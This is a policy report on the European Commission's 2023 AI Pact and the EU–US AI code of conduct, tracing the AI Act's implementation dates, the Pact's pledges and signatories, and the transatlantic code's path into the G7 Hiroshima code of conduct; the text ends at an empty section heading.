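# The AI Pact and the EU–US AI Code of Conduct: Two European Commission Initiatives of 2023

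## What were the two initiatives, and why were they proposed in 2023?

In late May 2023, two members of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), proposed voluntary schemes for artificial intelligence companies within about a week of each other. Thierry Breton's AI Pact invited companies to start complying with the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence, before they had to. Margrethe Vestager proposed a transatlantic code, a short set of principles that the EU and the United States would draft together and that other countries and companies could then adopt.

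Both commissioners wanted to cover the time between their proposals and the dates when the AI Act's duties begin to apply, which this report calls the interim period. Nobody knew in May 2023 how long that period would be, because the Act was not yet law.

### The AI Act in May 2023

An EU law starts as a Commission proposal. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopt a position and negotiate a common text. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and the governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its position only on 14 June 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Europe introduces first-ever AI rules* (2023), so the final talks between Parliament and the governments had not begun when Breton and Vestager proposed the two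 initiatives. Newman's *EU, US push for ‘global AI code of conduct’ by year-end* (2023) reported that the talks were expected to finish by the end of the year. They finished on 9 December, but both institutions still had to adopt the text formally.

This pace was not unusual for EU lawmaking, but it looked slow after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission had written its proposal. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, in *The latest dimension of the global race for an AI governance framework*, traced the rush of governance schemes in 2023 to that release. Some business leaders and technologists asked for a six-month halt on powerful new models. A later statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among others, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bertuzzi noted that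 many people were somewhat sceptical of these appeals, partly because the signatories were building the technology themselves and partly because talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI could already cause.

Europe did have some law it could apply to chatbots. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT over privacy violations and let it return a few weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes. But privacy law covers personal data, and it largely didn't address much of what worried officials about chatbots, such as their ability to produce convincing false text in bulk. After the Italian decision, European data protection authorities set up a task force on ChatGPT, but it was moving slowly.

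At the end of May, before a meeting with US officials in Sweden, Vestager estimated that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best. "That is obviously way too late," she told reporters, according to a Reuters story published in The New Daily as *‘We need to act now’*. She called for a voluntary code within months and wanted agreement on specifics rather than general statements. A few days later, as Newman reported, she said the law would "only have legislative effects in 2026".

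Breton made much the same forecast in a television interview, which Digital Watch, a digital policy newsletter, summarised on 5 June. He expected the rules to become binding in around two or three years. The two commissioners therefore agreed on roughly how long the wait would be, but differed over what to do in the meantime.

### What the law requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act* explains that the 2021 proposal already had this design. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the top level, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams, decides on credit or evaluates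 evidence for the police. A company that wants to sell one must first assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and detailed documentation, and make sure that people can oversee it. Systems at the third level have only disclosure requirements, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are dealing with a machine. The fourth level covers everything else, from spam filters to video games, and has no new rules. The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU at this level.

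A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is hard to classify under this scheme because it has no single use, so the law has separate rules for developers of these models. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most capable or most widely used models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include loss of human control and help with chemical or biological weapons.

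Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Brussels think tank CEPS who had helped shape the legislation, told Bertuzzi in mid-2023 that its risk categories were "written in the sand", since the technology was moving too fast for any fixed list. He thought a procedure for updating them mattered most. His worry was different from Vestager's, because a law can arrive on time and still describe the wrong systems.

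### The forecast and the actual timetable

The AI Act's duties apply in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as amended in 2026. The last column below shows the time from the end of May 2023, when Vestager made her estimate.

| Date | What happens | Time since the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 1 year 2 months |
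| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply, as does a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI | 1 year 8 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 years 2 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; enforcement begins, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban applies to systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 3 years 6 months |
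| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, education and policing | 4 years 6 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk systems built into regulated products such as lifts and toys | 5 years 2 months |

Vestager's forecast ran from about the end of November 2025 to the end of May 2026. It was a good forecast for the law as legislators first adopted it, which set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, two months after her range ended. But developers of general-purpose AI models, the technology that had caused the alarm, came under legal duties earlier than she forecast, after 26 months. Bertuzzi had mentioned in 2023 that lawmakers might bring this part forward.

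For the first year, from August 2025 to August 2026, developers had to comply with those duties, but the European Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. The Commission says that during that year its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from developers and discussed their risk assessments with them. Most of the developers concerned had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that sets out how to meet the legal duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement the following day.

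The forecast proved far too optimistic for high-risk systems because of the amendment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the governments gave their final approval on 29 June. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August, and negotiators gave changing that date the highest priority, according to a Council press release that the EU's diplomatic service republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July and removed the deadline six days before it was due.

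The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive fields by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the legislators explained that the technical standards for compliance were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. They argued that keeping the original dates would have raised the cost of compliance considerably.

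The interim period therefore has no single end date. It ended in stages for banned practices and for general-purpose AI models, but for makers of recruitment software or exam-marking tools it was still running in December 2026, three and a half years after the two commissioners set out to cover it.

### Three commissioners and one policy field

Two commissioners launched two schemes in the same fortnight partly because of how Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had divided the work in 2019. She made Vestager, a Danish politician, Executive Vice-President for "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age", coordinating all the commissioners who dealt with digital matters. Vestager was also competition commissioner, in charge of the Commission's competition department. But the Centre for European Policy's *Von der Leyen’s tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019) lists the digital policy department,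 DG CONNECT, under the Internal Market commissioner, whose work Vestager was to coordinate.

So one commissioner steered digital policy and another had most of the officials who worked on it. Before the new Commission took office, the think tank Bruegel discussed the arrangement under the heading "Significant Concerns of Overlap?" Vestager was to strengthen Europe's technological leadership, and the Internal Market commissioner was to contribute. Marcus (2019), in *Questions to Sylvie Goulard, Commissioner designate for Internal Market*, likewise contrasted Vestager's coordinating role with the direct responsibility Goulard would have for the digital economy. Goulard was the first candidate for the Internal Market post, but Parliament rejected her in October 2019. The job went to Breton, a former French economy minister who had run France Telecom and the technology company Atos.

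According to the European Commission's *Thierry Breton* page, Breton's duties included investment and policy on artificial intelligence, and "leading on" the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vestager's coordinating brief covered the European approach to artificial intelligence and steering work on the same act. Although leading and steering were formally different roles, in practice either commissioner could present a new AI scheme as part of the job, and both did so in May 2023.

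Věra Jourová, from Czechia, was the third. As Vice-President for Values and Transparency, she dealt with the rule of law, elections and disinformation. Von der Leyen explained in her mission letter to Jourová (European Commission, 2022) that each vice-president would steer a group of commissioners, but only the three executive vice-presidents would also manage a policy area with a department under their authority. Jourová was an ordinary vice-president, so she had influence over colleagues' work but no department of her own.

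### The TTC and the G7

The AI Pact needed only the Commission and willing companies, while the transatlantic code required a partner government. Vestager could seek agreement on the code in two places.

The Trade and Technology Council (TTC), set up in 2021, was a forum in which EU commissioners and members of the US cabinet met about twice a year to coordinate trade and technology policy. Vestager announced the transatlantic code around the TTC's meeting in Luleå, Sweden, at the end of May. The TTC had already produced a joint roadmap on AI, intended to give the two sides a common vocabulary and common methods for managing risk. The National Law Review presented the code as part of that roadmap.

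The other was the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose meetings the EU also takes part in. Its leaders had started the Hiroshima process, a round of talks on advanced AI, at their summit in Japan on 19 May 2023. According to JURIST's *EU dispatch* (2023), the process was to study the risks and opportunities of generative AI, write international guiding principles for its developers, and encourage cooperation on responsible tools and practices. Bertuzzi reported that the transatlantic code was meant to build on this work. Vestager told journalists on 5 June that the G7's leaders wanted a result by the end of the year and that she hoped to be quicker.

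Neither body can pass a law, so anything they produced would bind companies only as far as the companies agreed to it or a government later wrote it into legislation.

### Whose code was it?

The transatlantic code was Vestager's initiative. Reuters, MLex and Digital Watch all attributed it to her within a week of the announcement, and Bertuzzi did shortly afterwards. But it is easy to find sources that link it to Jourová, for two largely unrelated reasons.

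On 5 June 2023, the same day Vestager explained the transatlantic code to journalists in Brussels, Jourová asked signatories of a different code, the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, to adopt technology that would "recognise AI content and clearly label it to users". The signatories of this existing voluntary agreement included Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but Twitter had recently left. Her request concerned services that could spread AI-generated disinformation, and Digital Watch was unsure whether it covered all of the companies' generative AI products. The request had no American partner and set no general principles for AI developers. Part of it has since become law, as the AI Act has required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026.

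The second reason is a change of personnel. On 5 September 2023, Vestager took unpaid leave to seek the presidency of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. That day, Crofts, Hirst and Gil (2023) reported in *Reynders, Jourová take on key EU posts as Vestager goes on leave* that Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, would take over competition and Jourová would oversee digital regulation. Murphy (2023) added in *EU Commission vice president temporarily steps down* that Vestager could return to her post if she did not get the bank job.

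Some coverage got Jourová's position wrong. Murphy called her an executive vice-president, which she was not, and the headline of Brno Daily's *Czech EU Commissioner Jourova To Take Over as Competition Commissioner* gave her Reynders's new role. The article itself is more useful because it reports what Jourová told Czech journalists. She said that she would coordinate everything to do with the digital transformation and that the AI Act still had to be finalised. She would also handle negotiations with the United States, among others, and represent the EU at G7 meetings. The list of her duties in the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Věra Jourová* confirms the coordinating role and links it to Vestager's "temporary withdrawal" from the Commission's work.

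Jourová thus took over the transatlantic code three months after its announcement, when the work was already moving into the Hiroshima process. She was in charge of it when G7 leaders endorsed their own code of conduct on 30 October. "Jourová's code" is a fair name for what the Commission was negotiating in the autumn of 2023, but the wrong one for the May proposal or the drafting that summer.

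## What was the AI Pact, and what have companies done under it?

The AI Pact began with a meeting in Brussels on 24 May 2023 between Breton and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Breton said afterwards that neither man thought Europe could "afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable". He said they had agreed to work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact, and that he wanted every major company in the field to join, European or not (Liboreiro, 2023, *'We can't afford to wait'*).

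This account of the agreement comes from the Commission. Google did not immediately answer Liboreiro's request for comment, and PYMNTS's *EC Say Google CEO Agrees Voluntary AI Rules Needed* attributed the news to two Commission officials. MLex's *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), a summary of Breton's official statement, reported only that Breton had asked Pichai to help. The safest conclusion is that Breton proposed a pact and that Google, which signed sixteen months later, raised no public objection.

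Nobody had yet worked out what the pact would contain. On the same day Breton told a committee of the European Parliament that he wanted an interim rulebook with the "broad outlines" of the AI Act, and mentioned labelling AI systems as one possibility. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Reuters that day that the company might pull out of Europe if it found the Act impossible to follow, Liboreiro noted.

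In a European Commission statement of 18 June, Breton said he would travel to San Francisco that week to discuss the Pact with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The statement did not mention Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Of these three companies, only OpenAI later signed. Breton also promised in June that the Pact would match the final text of the AI Act, so the Commission could not finish the pledges until legislators had finished the law.

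### From a call for interest to the first signing

The Commission opened a call for interest in November 2023 at the European AI Alliance Assembly. Access Partnership's *European Commission unveils AI Pact* (2023) described the call as open to companies worldwide. According to the text of the call, the European Commission's *AI Pact*, companies would declare which parts of the coming law they meant to follow early and what they were doing to comply with each. The Commission would publish these declarations, and it told companies they could expect more public trust and a "first-mover advantage".

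Expressing interest was free, and the number of interested companies rose quickly. Von der Leyen put it at around 100 in December 2023, in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement*. By 1 August 2024 it was about 700, Kroet (2024) reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*. Cisco was then "looking into signing up", and IBM's head of EU policy called the Pact a good idea. Both companies eventually signed.

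In May 2024 the Commission urged companies to act early so that AI would be used safely before the European elections in June, according to Covington's *European Commission Calls on Industry to Commit to the AI Pact* (2024). But it published no pledges, even in draft, until 22 July, about six weeks after the vote. Privacy World's *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact* (2024) gives the rest of the schedule: comments until 21 August, a workshop on 4 September and the first signatures by October.

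The Commission kept to that schedule and announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024. Breton had resigned on 16 September, accusing von der Leyen of having asked France to replace him as its candidate for the next Commission. His departure did not delay the signing, but the Pact had already missed much of the interim period he had proposed it for. Companies made their first pledges sixteen months into that period, almost two months after the AI Act entered into force.

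### What a pledger promises

The EU AI Office (2024), the Commission department that runs the Pact, wrote three core commitments that every pledger accepts. Another seventeen commitments are optional, ten for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that deploy them (use them in their own work).

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. It might keep its pledges like this:

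| Commitment | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Core: adopt an AI governance strategy | Put one manager in charge of AI and require that manager's approval before a new AI feature goes on sale |
| Core: map likely high-risk systems | List all its AI features and flag the one that ranks applicants, but not the one that summarises meetings |
| Core: promote AI literacy | Teach sales and support staff how the ranking works and where it tends to go wrong |
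| Optional: keep logs | Record each ranking so that someone can trace the cause of a complaint |
| Optional: inform deployers | Tell employers which kinds of job the software handles badly |
| Optional: ensure human oversight | Let recruiters see and overrule every rejection |

An employer that buys the software could make pledges of its own, such as telling workers' representatives about it and explaining adverse decisions to the people affected. Other optional pledges covered labelling deepfakes and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

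Atlassian, a workplace software company, for example, made five pledges: the three core ones, and promises to give business customers information about its AI and to design its products so that users recognise when they are interacting with AI (Atlassian, 2025).

The pledges are softly worded. Pledgers agree to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" the commitments, and they map their high-risk systems only "to the extent feasible". The first core commitment is partly a promise to use more AI, since the strategy it calls for is meant to "foster the uptake of AI in the organisation". Jennings-Trace points out in *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up* that a pledger that does nothing faces no penalty. The only pressure comes from publicity, because pledgers let the AI Office publish their commitments and agree to report on the results after twelve months. The pledge text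 includes no procedure for checking those reports.

It also leaves out general-purpose AI models. A footnote says organisations should not include requirements for these models in their pledges, because the Codes of Practice would mostly deal with them. Although Breton had proposed the Pact during the alarm over ChatGPT, OpenAI's pledges could cover ChatGPT only as a product, for instance by marking its output as AI-generated, and not how the company trained or tested the underlying model.

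### Who signed and who stayed out

The AI Pact had 115 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) reported that they came from industries including banking, healthcare, cars and aeronautics, and that more than half had also made optional pledges.

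Meta and the French developer Mistral were not among the AI Pact's signatories. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* also listed Apple, Anthropic and TikTok as non-signatories, and *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) added X.

Meta's spokesperson told The Independent that the company was concentrating on its compliance work under the AI Act and might join the Pact later, so the words "snub" and "refuse" were too strong. Meta's answer is reasonable, because a company already preparing for the law gains little from the Pact beyond publicity and would have to write a report. But Meta also warned that the EU could miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", which suggests it had wider objections to European regulation. Apple had given no reason, according to AppleInsider's *Apple, Meta ignore EU artificial intelligence regulatory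 initiative for now*.

Morucci (2024) thought in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* that some companies' absence from the Pact was a bad sign for the effectiveness of European standards. The Commission replied that the Pact was voluntary and that companies would eventually have to do the work anyway. A company's absence is weak evidence of how it will treat the law. Anthropic, for example, stayed out of the Pact but later said it would sign the Code of Practice, which covers the general-purpose models that the Pact leaves out.

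None of the six companies had joined by July 2026, when the European Commission's list of pledgers had 250 names.

### What the first year's figures show

The Commission held an event in Brussels on 15 December 2025 to mark the Pact's first year. The Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) recorded 3,265 member organisations, more than 230 pledgers and 105 progress reports.

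Only about 7% of the Pact's 3,265 members had therefore pledged anything. The rest belonged to the network, which is open to universities, charities and civil servants as well as companies, and mainly offers webinars and a place to exchange advice. Counting all members as companies complying early with the AI Act overstates the number roughly fourteenfold.

The 105 reports came from at most 46% of pledgers, but this figure understates compliance because reports fall due a year after a company joins, so many pledgers still had time. If only the 115 first signatories owed a report, and all the reports came from them, about 91% had delivered. The true rate was probably lower, since other companies joined in late 2024 and would have owed reports too.

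Of the pledgers, 63% were from the EU, 23% from the United States and 14% from elsewhere. Most (63%) both developed and deployed AI systems, while 18% only deployed them and 14% only developed them. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* reports that the remaining 5% fitted none of these categories. Software, IT services, and cloud and telecoms companies made up 69% of pledgers. The Pact thus reached technology suppliers much more than the employers, schools and public bodies that will use many of the high-risk systems.

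The Commission also stated that "all signatories have initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments. The reports cannot establish this, because at least 125 pledgers had not sent one. Officials may have had other information or counted signing as a start. Starting an internal process also requires little, since holding a meeting could count. In *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary*, Lam (2026), who attended the event for the legal technology company Jus Mundi, a pledger, wrote only that all pledgers had "committed to" the three actions.

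The Commission also said in December 2025 that more than half of the signatories had gone beyond their commitments, through human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-generated content. It had given the same share and almost the same list on the day of the first signing, when these were still promises. The figure may only count companies that chose optional pledges, so it is not good evidence that they carried them out.

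The reports are more informative about practical matters. Many companies adapted the procedures and teams they had built for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They complained that standards and guidance were arriving late and that it was hard to see how the AI Act fitted with other legislation. Companies have little reason to invent such complaints to look good, although they do have a reason to ask for lighter rules.

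The Commission reported the strongest progress on AI literacy. However, the AI Act had made staff AI literacy a legal duty in February 2025, about four months after the Pact was first signed. Companies had been under that duty for ten months when they reported, so they may have offered training courses more because of the law than because of the Pact.

### Would the pledgers have done it anyway?

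The main objection to the Pact is that it is voluntary. In June 2023, before it had any content, the lawyers De Cicco, Murphy and Helleputte warned in *The EU Approach to AI Regulation* that its opt-in nature "might impair the benefit". Companies that already take compliance seriously can sign with little effort, while those that most need pressure can stay out. If so, the Pact changes little, however many companies join.

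The pledgers' stated reasons support this. Kroet (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* that Snap joined because its "values and ongoing efforts" already matched the Act's aims. OpenAI said that the core priorities fitted its mission. Atlassian wrote that the Pact had prompted it to look closely at its "ongoing" governance programmes, which is a smaller effect than if the Pact had led it to create them. The pledgers also include companies that sell AI governance software, such as Credo AI and Saidot, and certification bodies such as DEKRA. They have a commercial interest in being seen to prepare for the Act.

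The Commission argues that willing companies can work out how to comply and share what they learn, a case for the Pact that doesn't depend on persuading reluctant ones. Larger companies that made pledges shared tools and expertise with start-ups, and a public collection of AI literacy practices drew on pledgers' experience. The AI Office's seven webinars drew more than 36,000 views and helped officials design the AI Act's information website and help desk. Companies also described the cost of compliance, and the Commission said their feedback contributed to the Digital Omnibus.

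This is the stronger argument, because self-selection weakens it much less. Companies that volunteer can discover that a guideline is unclear just as well as companies that are required to comply. But the evidence is still thin. The Commission counted views, not people or changes in what they did, and it did not say how many start-ups received help or which amendments came from pledgers. Feedback from volunteers can also mislead officials about other companies, since a company with a large privacy team will find the Act easier to comply with than one without.

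The Commission's figures show that some companies say they prepared early and what they found difficult, but they don't show whether the Pact caused any of that preparation. Measuring its effect would require knowing what similar companies did without signing, which the figures don't include. A researcher could compare pledgers with non-pledgers of the same size and industry, ideally from before September 2024, and check whether each had actually mapped its high-risk systems.

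### The Pact after the AI Act's dates moved

Growth slowed from roughly ten new pledgers a month at first to about three a month by July 2026. The Pact had 115 pledgers in September 2024 and more than 200 by the time *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* was published in May 2025. It passed 230 by December 2025, and the Commission's list had 250 names in July 2026.

The European Commission was still promoting the Pact on its *AI Act* page in September 2026, after the amendment had postponed the high-risk duties. The postponement lengthened the Pact without changing its text, because each pledge lasts until the matching part of the law applies. A company that signed in September 2024 to prepare for the rules on hiring software will now be a volunteer for 38 months instead of the 22 it expected. New companies can sign until the Act applies in full, now August 2028.

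In May 2024 the Commission said that companies would report regularly, but the final pledges require only one report, after twelve months. A company that was among the first to sign and reported in December 2025 has therefore not promised to report again on its work on high-risk systems, although the duties for most such systems are still a year or more away.

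## What was the EU–US code of conduct, and how did it become a G7 code?

Vestager described the idea to reporters on 23 May 2023, the day before Breton met Pichai. She said the AI Act would need another year or two to take effect even if legislators agreed on it by December, so the EU needed "something to bridge that period of time". She wanted to discuss with the Americans what companies should do "as a minimum before legislation kicks in". The transatlantic code did not yet have a name, but the plan already involved the G7. According to Ynetnews' *EU, U.S. to seek stopgap standards for AI*, Vestager thought that talks in the TTC could make the G7's work on AI more concrete.

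### What Vestager announced in Luleå

The TTC met in Luleå eight days later, on 31 May, and Vestager announced the code there during a panel on large AI models. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) describes it as a joint initiative to draft voluntary standards for businesses. At a news conference, Vestager promised a draft "within the next weeks" and a final proposal for industry to sign "very, very soon". She then said in a tweet that the code could include external audits and watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it), as reported in *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (Blenkinsop, 2023).

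Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, publicly supported the announcement. He described a "fierce urgency" to act and argued that new technologies almost always arrive before governments know how to regulate them. He said the code would be open to "all like-minded countries". Vestager hoped to bring in Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), and on the panel she also mentioned Indonesia.

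At this stage, the "joint" code was a two-page European proposal. Digital Watch described its subject as basic non-binding principles on transparency and risk assessment. In an interview in *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (Hendrix, 2023), Mark Scott, a Politico journalist who had been in Luleå and had spoken to Vestager, said that the Commission had written the paper by itself and that Vestager had handed it to Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, over lunch. It was unclear whether the Commerce Department and the White House's National Security Council would accept it.

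The EU and the US committed to much less in writing. The AI section of their joint statement (White House, 2023) does not mention a code. They agreed to add "special emphasis on generative AI" to their existing roadmap and said this work would "complement" the Hiroshima process. The other results were three new expert groups and a list of 65 AI terms, with American and European interpretations and some shared definitions.

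The code was probably omitted because it came up too late, not because the United States vetoed it. Scott told Hendrix that the code had been added to the agenda at the last minute, while the technical work had been going on for about two years. Officials normally negotiate such statements in advance, so a paper handed over at lunch on the last day would have had little chance of getting in. Still, the omission means that the United States had promised only what Blinken and Raimondo said aloud.

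Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the panel that AI was progressing fast and that people were bad at measuring it. He wanted the EU and the United States to fund the development of standards and tests before adopting common ones. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked for rigorous audits that companies could not capture. Outside auditors need a standard to audit against, so if Amodei was right, a code written within weeks could have demanded audits without being able to explain how to do them.

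### Doubts in Washington

American officials disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. Some in the White House and the Commerce Department supported the EU's strong measures for products such as ChatGPT, while national security officials and some in the State Department feared that aggressive regulation would put the country at a competitive disadvantage. The disagreement left the United States without a coherent response to the EU's plans in Luleå, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT’s Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU’s AI Rules*, which reproduced the account of unnamed people involved in the discussions. Tech Monitor quoted a National Security Council spokesman as saying only that the administration was working towards a "cohesive and comprehensive approach".

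Tech Monitor concluded that it might be hard to convince the White House to support the code. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the officials were arguing about binding rules. Someone who feared regulation could easily support a voluntary code, and Blinken, whose department included some of the sceptics, did support it. The disagreement probably had more effect on the code's contents than on whether the White House would support it, since the sceptics were likely to see a two-page paper from the Commission, which had proposed the AI Act, as a first instalment of that Act.

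### From the TTC to the G7

Raimondo said on the panel in Luleå that the TTC's work would ultimately be folded into the G7. The law firm Covington wrote on its blog Inside Privacy (2023) that the EU and the United States intended to finish the code, present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal and encourage companies to sign. The move to the G7 was therefore part of the plan, but the G7 members ended up negotiating the text themselves instead of receiving a finished proposal.

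Before they published anything, the United States produced its own list. On 21 July, seven weeks after Luleå, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "an important first step". A fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments and adds that the United States wanted them to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. The White House's list of twenty governments it had consulted about the commitments included all six other G7 countries but did not include the European Commission.

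In a statement on 7 September, the G7's digital ministers committed to writing a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and set out ten draft principles as its basis (G7, 2023). They cited a report on generative AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly wealthy countries, had compiled over the summer. They did not mention the TTC or the transatlantic code.

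Jourová, who had taken over the EU's digital policy two days before that statement, travelled to Kyoto in October for a United Nations forum on internet governance. There she and a Japanese minister launched a public consultation on the G7 code, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). Reuters' *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* reported that she called the code a bridge until regulation was in place. Vestager had made the same argument in May.

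From 13 to 20 October the Commission ran a survey on the draft principles, which now numbered eleven. EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence* explained that the answers would inform the EU's position in the final negotiations. Respondents had a week to comment and negotiators then had ten days to use the answers, so the survey can hardly have changed much.

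G7 leaders endorsed the principles and the code on 30 October, five months after the Luleå meeting. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to applying the code and promised to update it as the technology changed.

### What the G7 code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. The table groups them by purpose and gives the nearest equivalent among the White House commitments of July 2023.

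| Purpose | Action in the G7 code | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk | 1. Test systems and reduce risks before and after release | Internal and external testing before release |
| | 2. Look for weaknesses and misuse after release | Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities |
| | 8. Prioritise research on risks | Prioritise research on societal risks |
| Informing others | 3. Publish what systems can and cannot do | The same |
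| | 4. Share information and report incidents | Share information on managing risks |
| | 7. Make AI-generated content identifiable | The same |
| Managing the organisation | 5. Adopt and publish risk management policies | None |
| | 6. Protect models against theft and leaks | The same |
| | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage data quality | None, though the research commitment covered privacy |
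| Wider aims | 9. Develop AI for problems such as climate change and health | The same |
| | 10. Help develop and adopt technical standards | None |

Under the first action, which is the longest, a developer should test a system at several points, in a secure environment, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. It should also keep records of how it built the system so that testers can trace a fault to its cause. The code lists risks to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical equipment, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

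Under this action, a company about to release a model that writes software would, for example, have testers try to make the model break into a computer network. The company would then add safeguards against whatever worked and test again. The code does not specify how much hacking ability is too much, and it acknowledges that the same ability can be useful for defence, so the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

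The seventh action covers Vestager's watermarking idea. Where technically feasible, a developer should attach data to its system's output that identifies the service or model that made it. The data need not identify the user. The developer should also try to offer a tool that checks whether its system produced a given piece of content. A newspaper could use the tool on a suspicious photograph, but a negative result would not rule out another company's system.

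Most of the actions come with qualifications such as "where appropriate", and each government may implement them in its own way. The code comes close to a prohibition in stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. But it does not specify who would decide whether a system does any of these things.

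### How much of the transatlantic draft reached the G7 text?

The Commission presented the two codes as one continuous effort. In *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), it said that it had "actively worked" with G7 partners on the code since announcing its intention in Luleå. This is good evidence that the same officials continued the project, but not that the G7 code reused the earlier text. The Commission did not say that the G7 had started from its two-page paper.

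The official documents do not reproduce that paper, so it can be compared with the G7 code only through the four ideas that Vestager and the press mentioned at the time. Three of them, transparency, risk assessment and watermarking, are clearly in the code. The fourth, external audits, appears only as "independent external testing", and the word "audit" does not occur in the code.

The White House commitments, however, contain the same ideas, and their wording is much closer. All eight have a counterpart in the G7 code and already had one among the ministers' ten principles in September. In July the American companies had promised to report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the ministers' third principle uses the same words. The passage on hacking tests is a longer match. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a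 September version of the promises, asks companies to test for cyber risks while "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 code has exactly these words, which two groups of negotiators would not have arrived at independently.

The G7 code also shows European influence, mainly in the parts that the White House list lacks. It calls for technical documentation and good-quality data, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, and refers several times to "placement on the market", a term from EU product law. Breton claimed in October that the AI Act's key principles had inspired international approaches. That is plausible for these passages, but the negotiators could have taken them directly from the draft AI Act, without the two-page paper.

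The documents therefore show fairly clearly that several sentences of the American commitments reached the G7 code, but not that any sentence of the transatlantic draft did. American officials may have borrowed from Vestager's paper for those commitments, since Raimondo had it seven weeks before the White House announced them. Nothing in the published texts confirms this, and the White House had begun its own talks with four of the seven companies in May.

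### Smaller firms and the code

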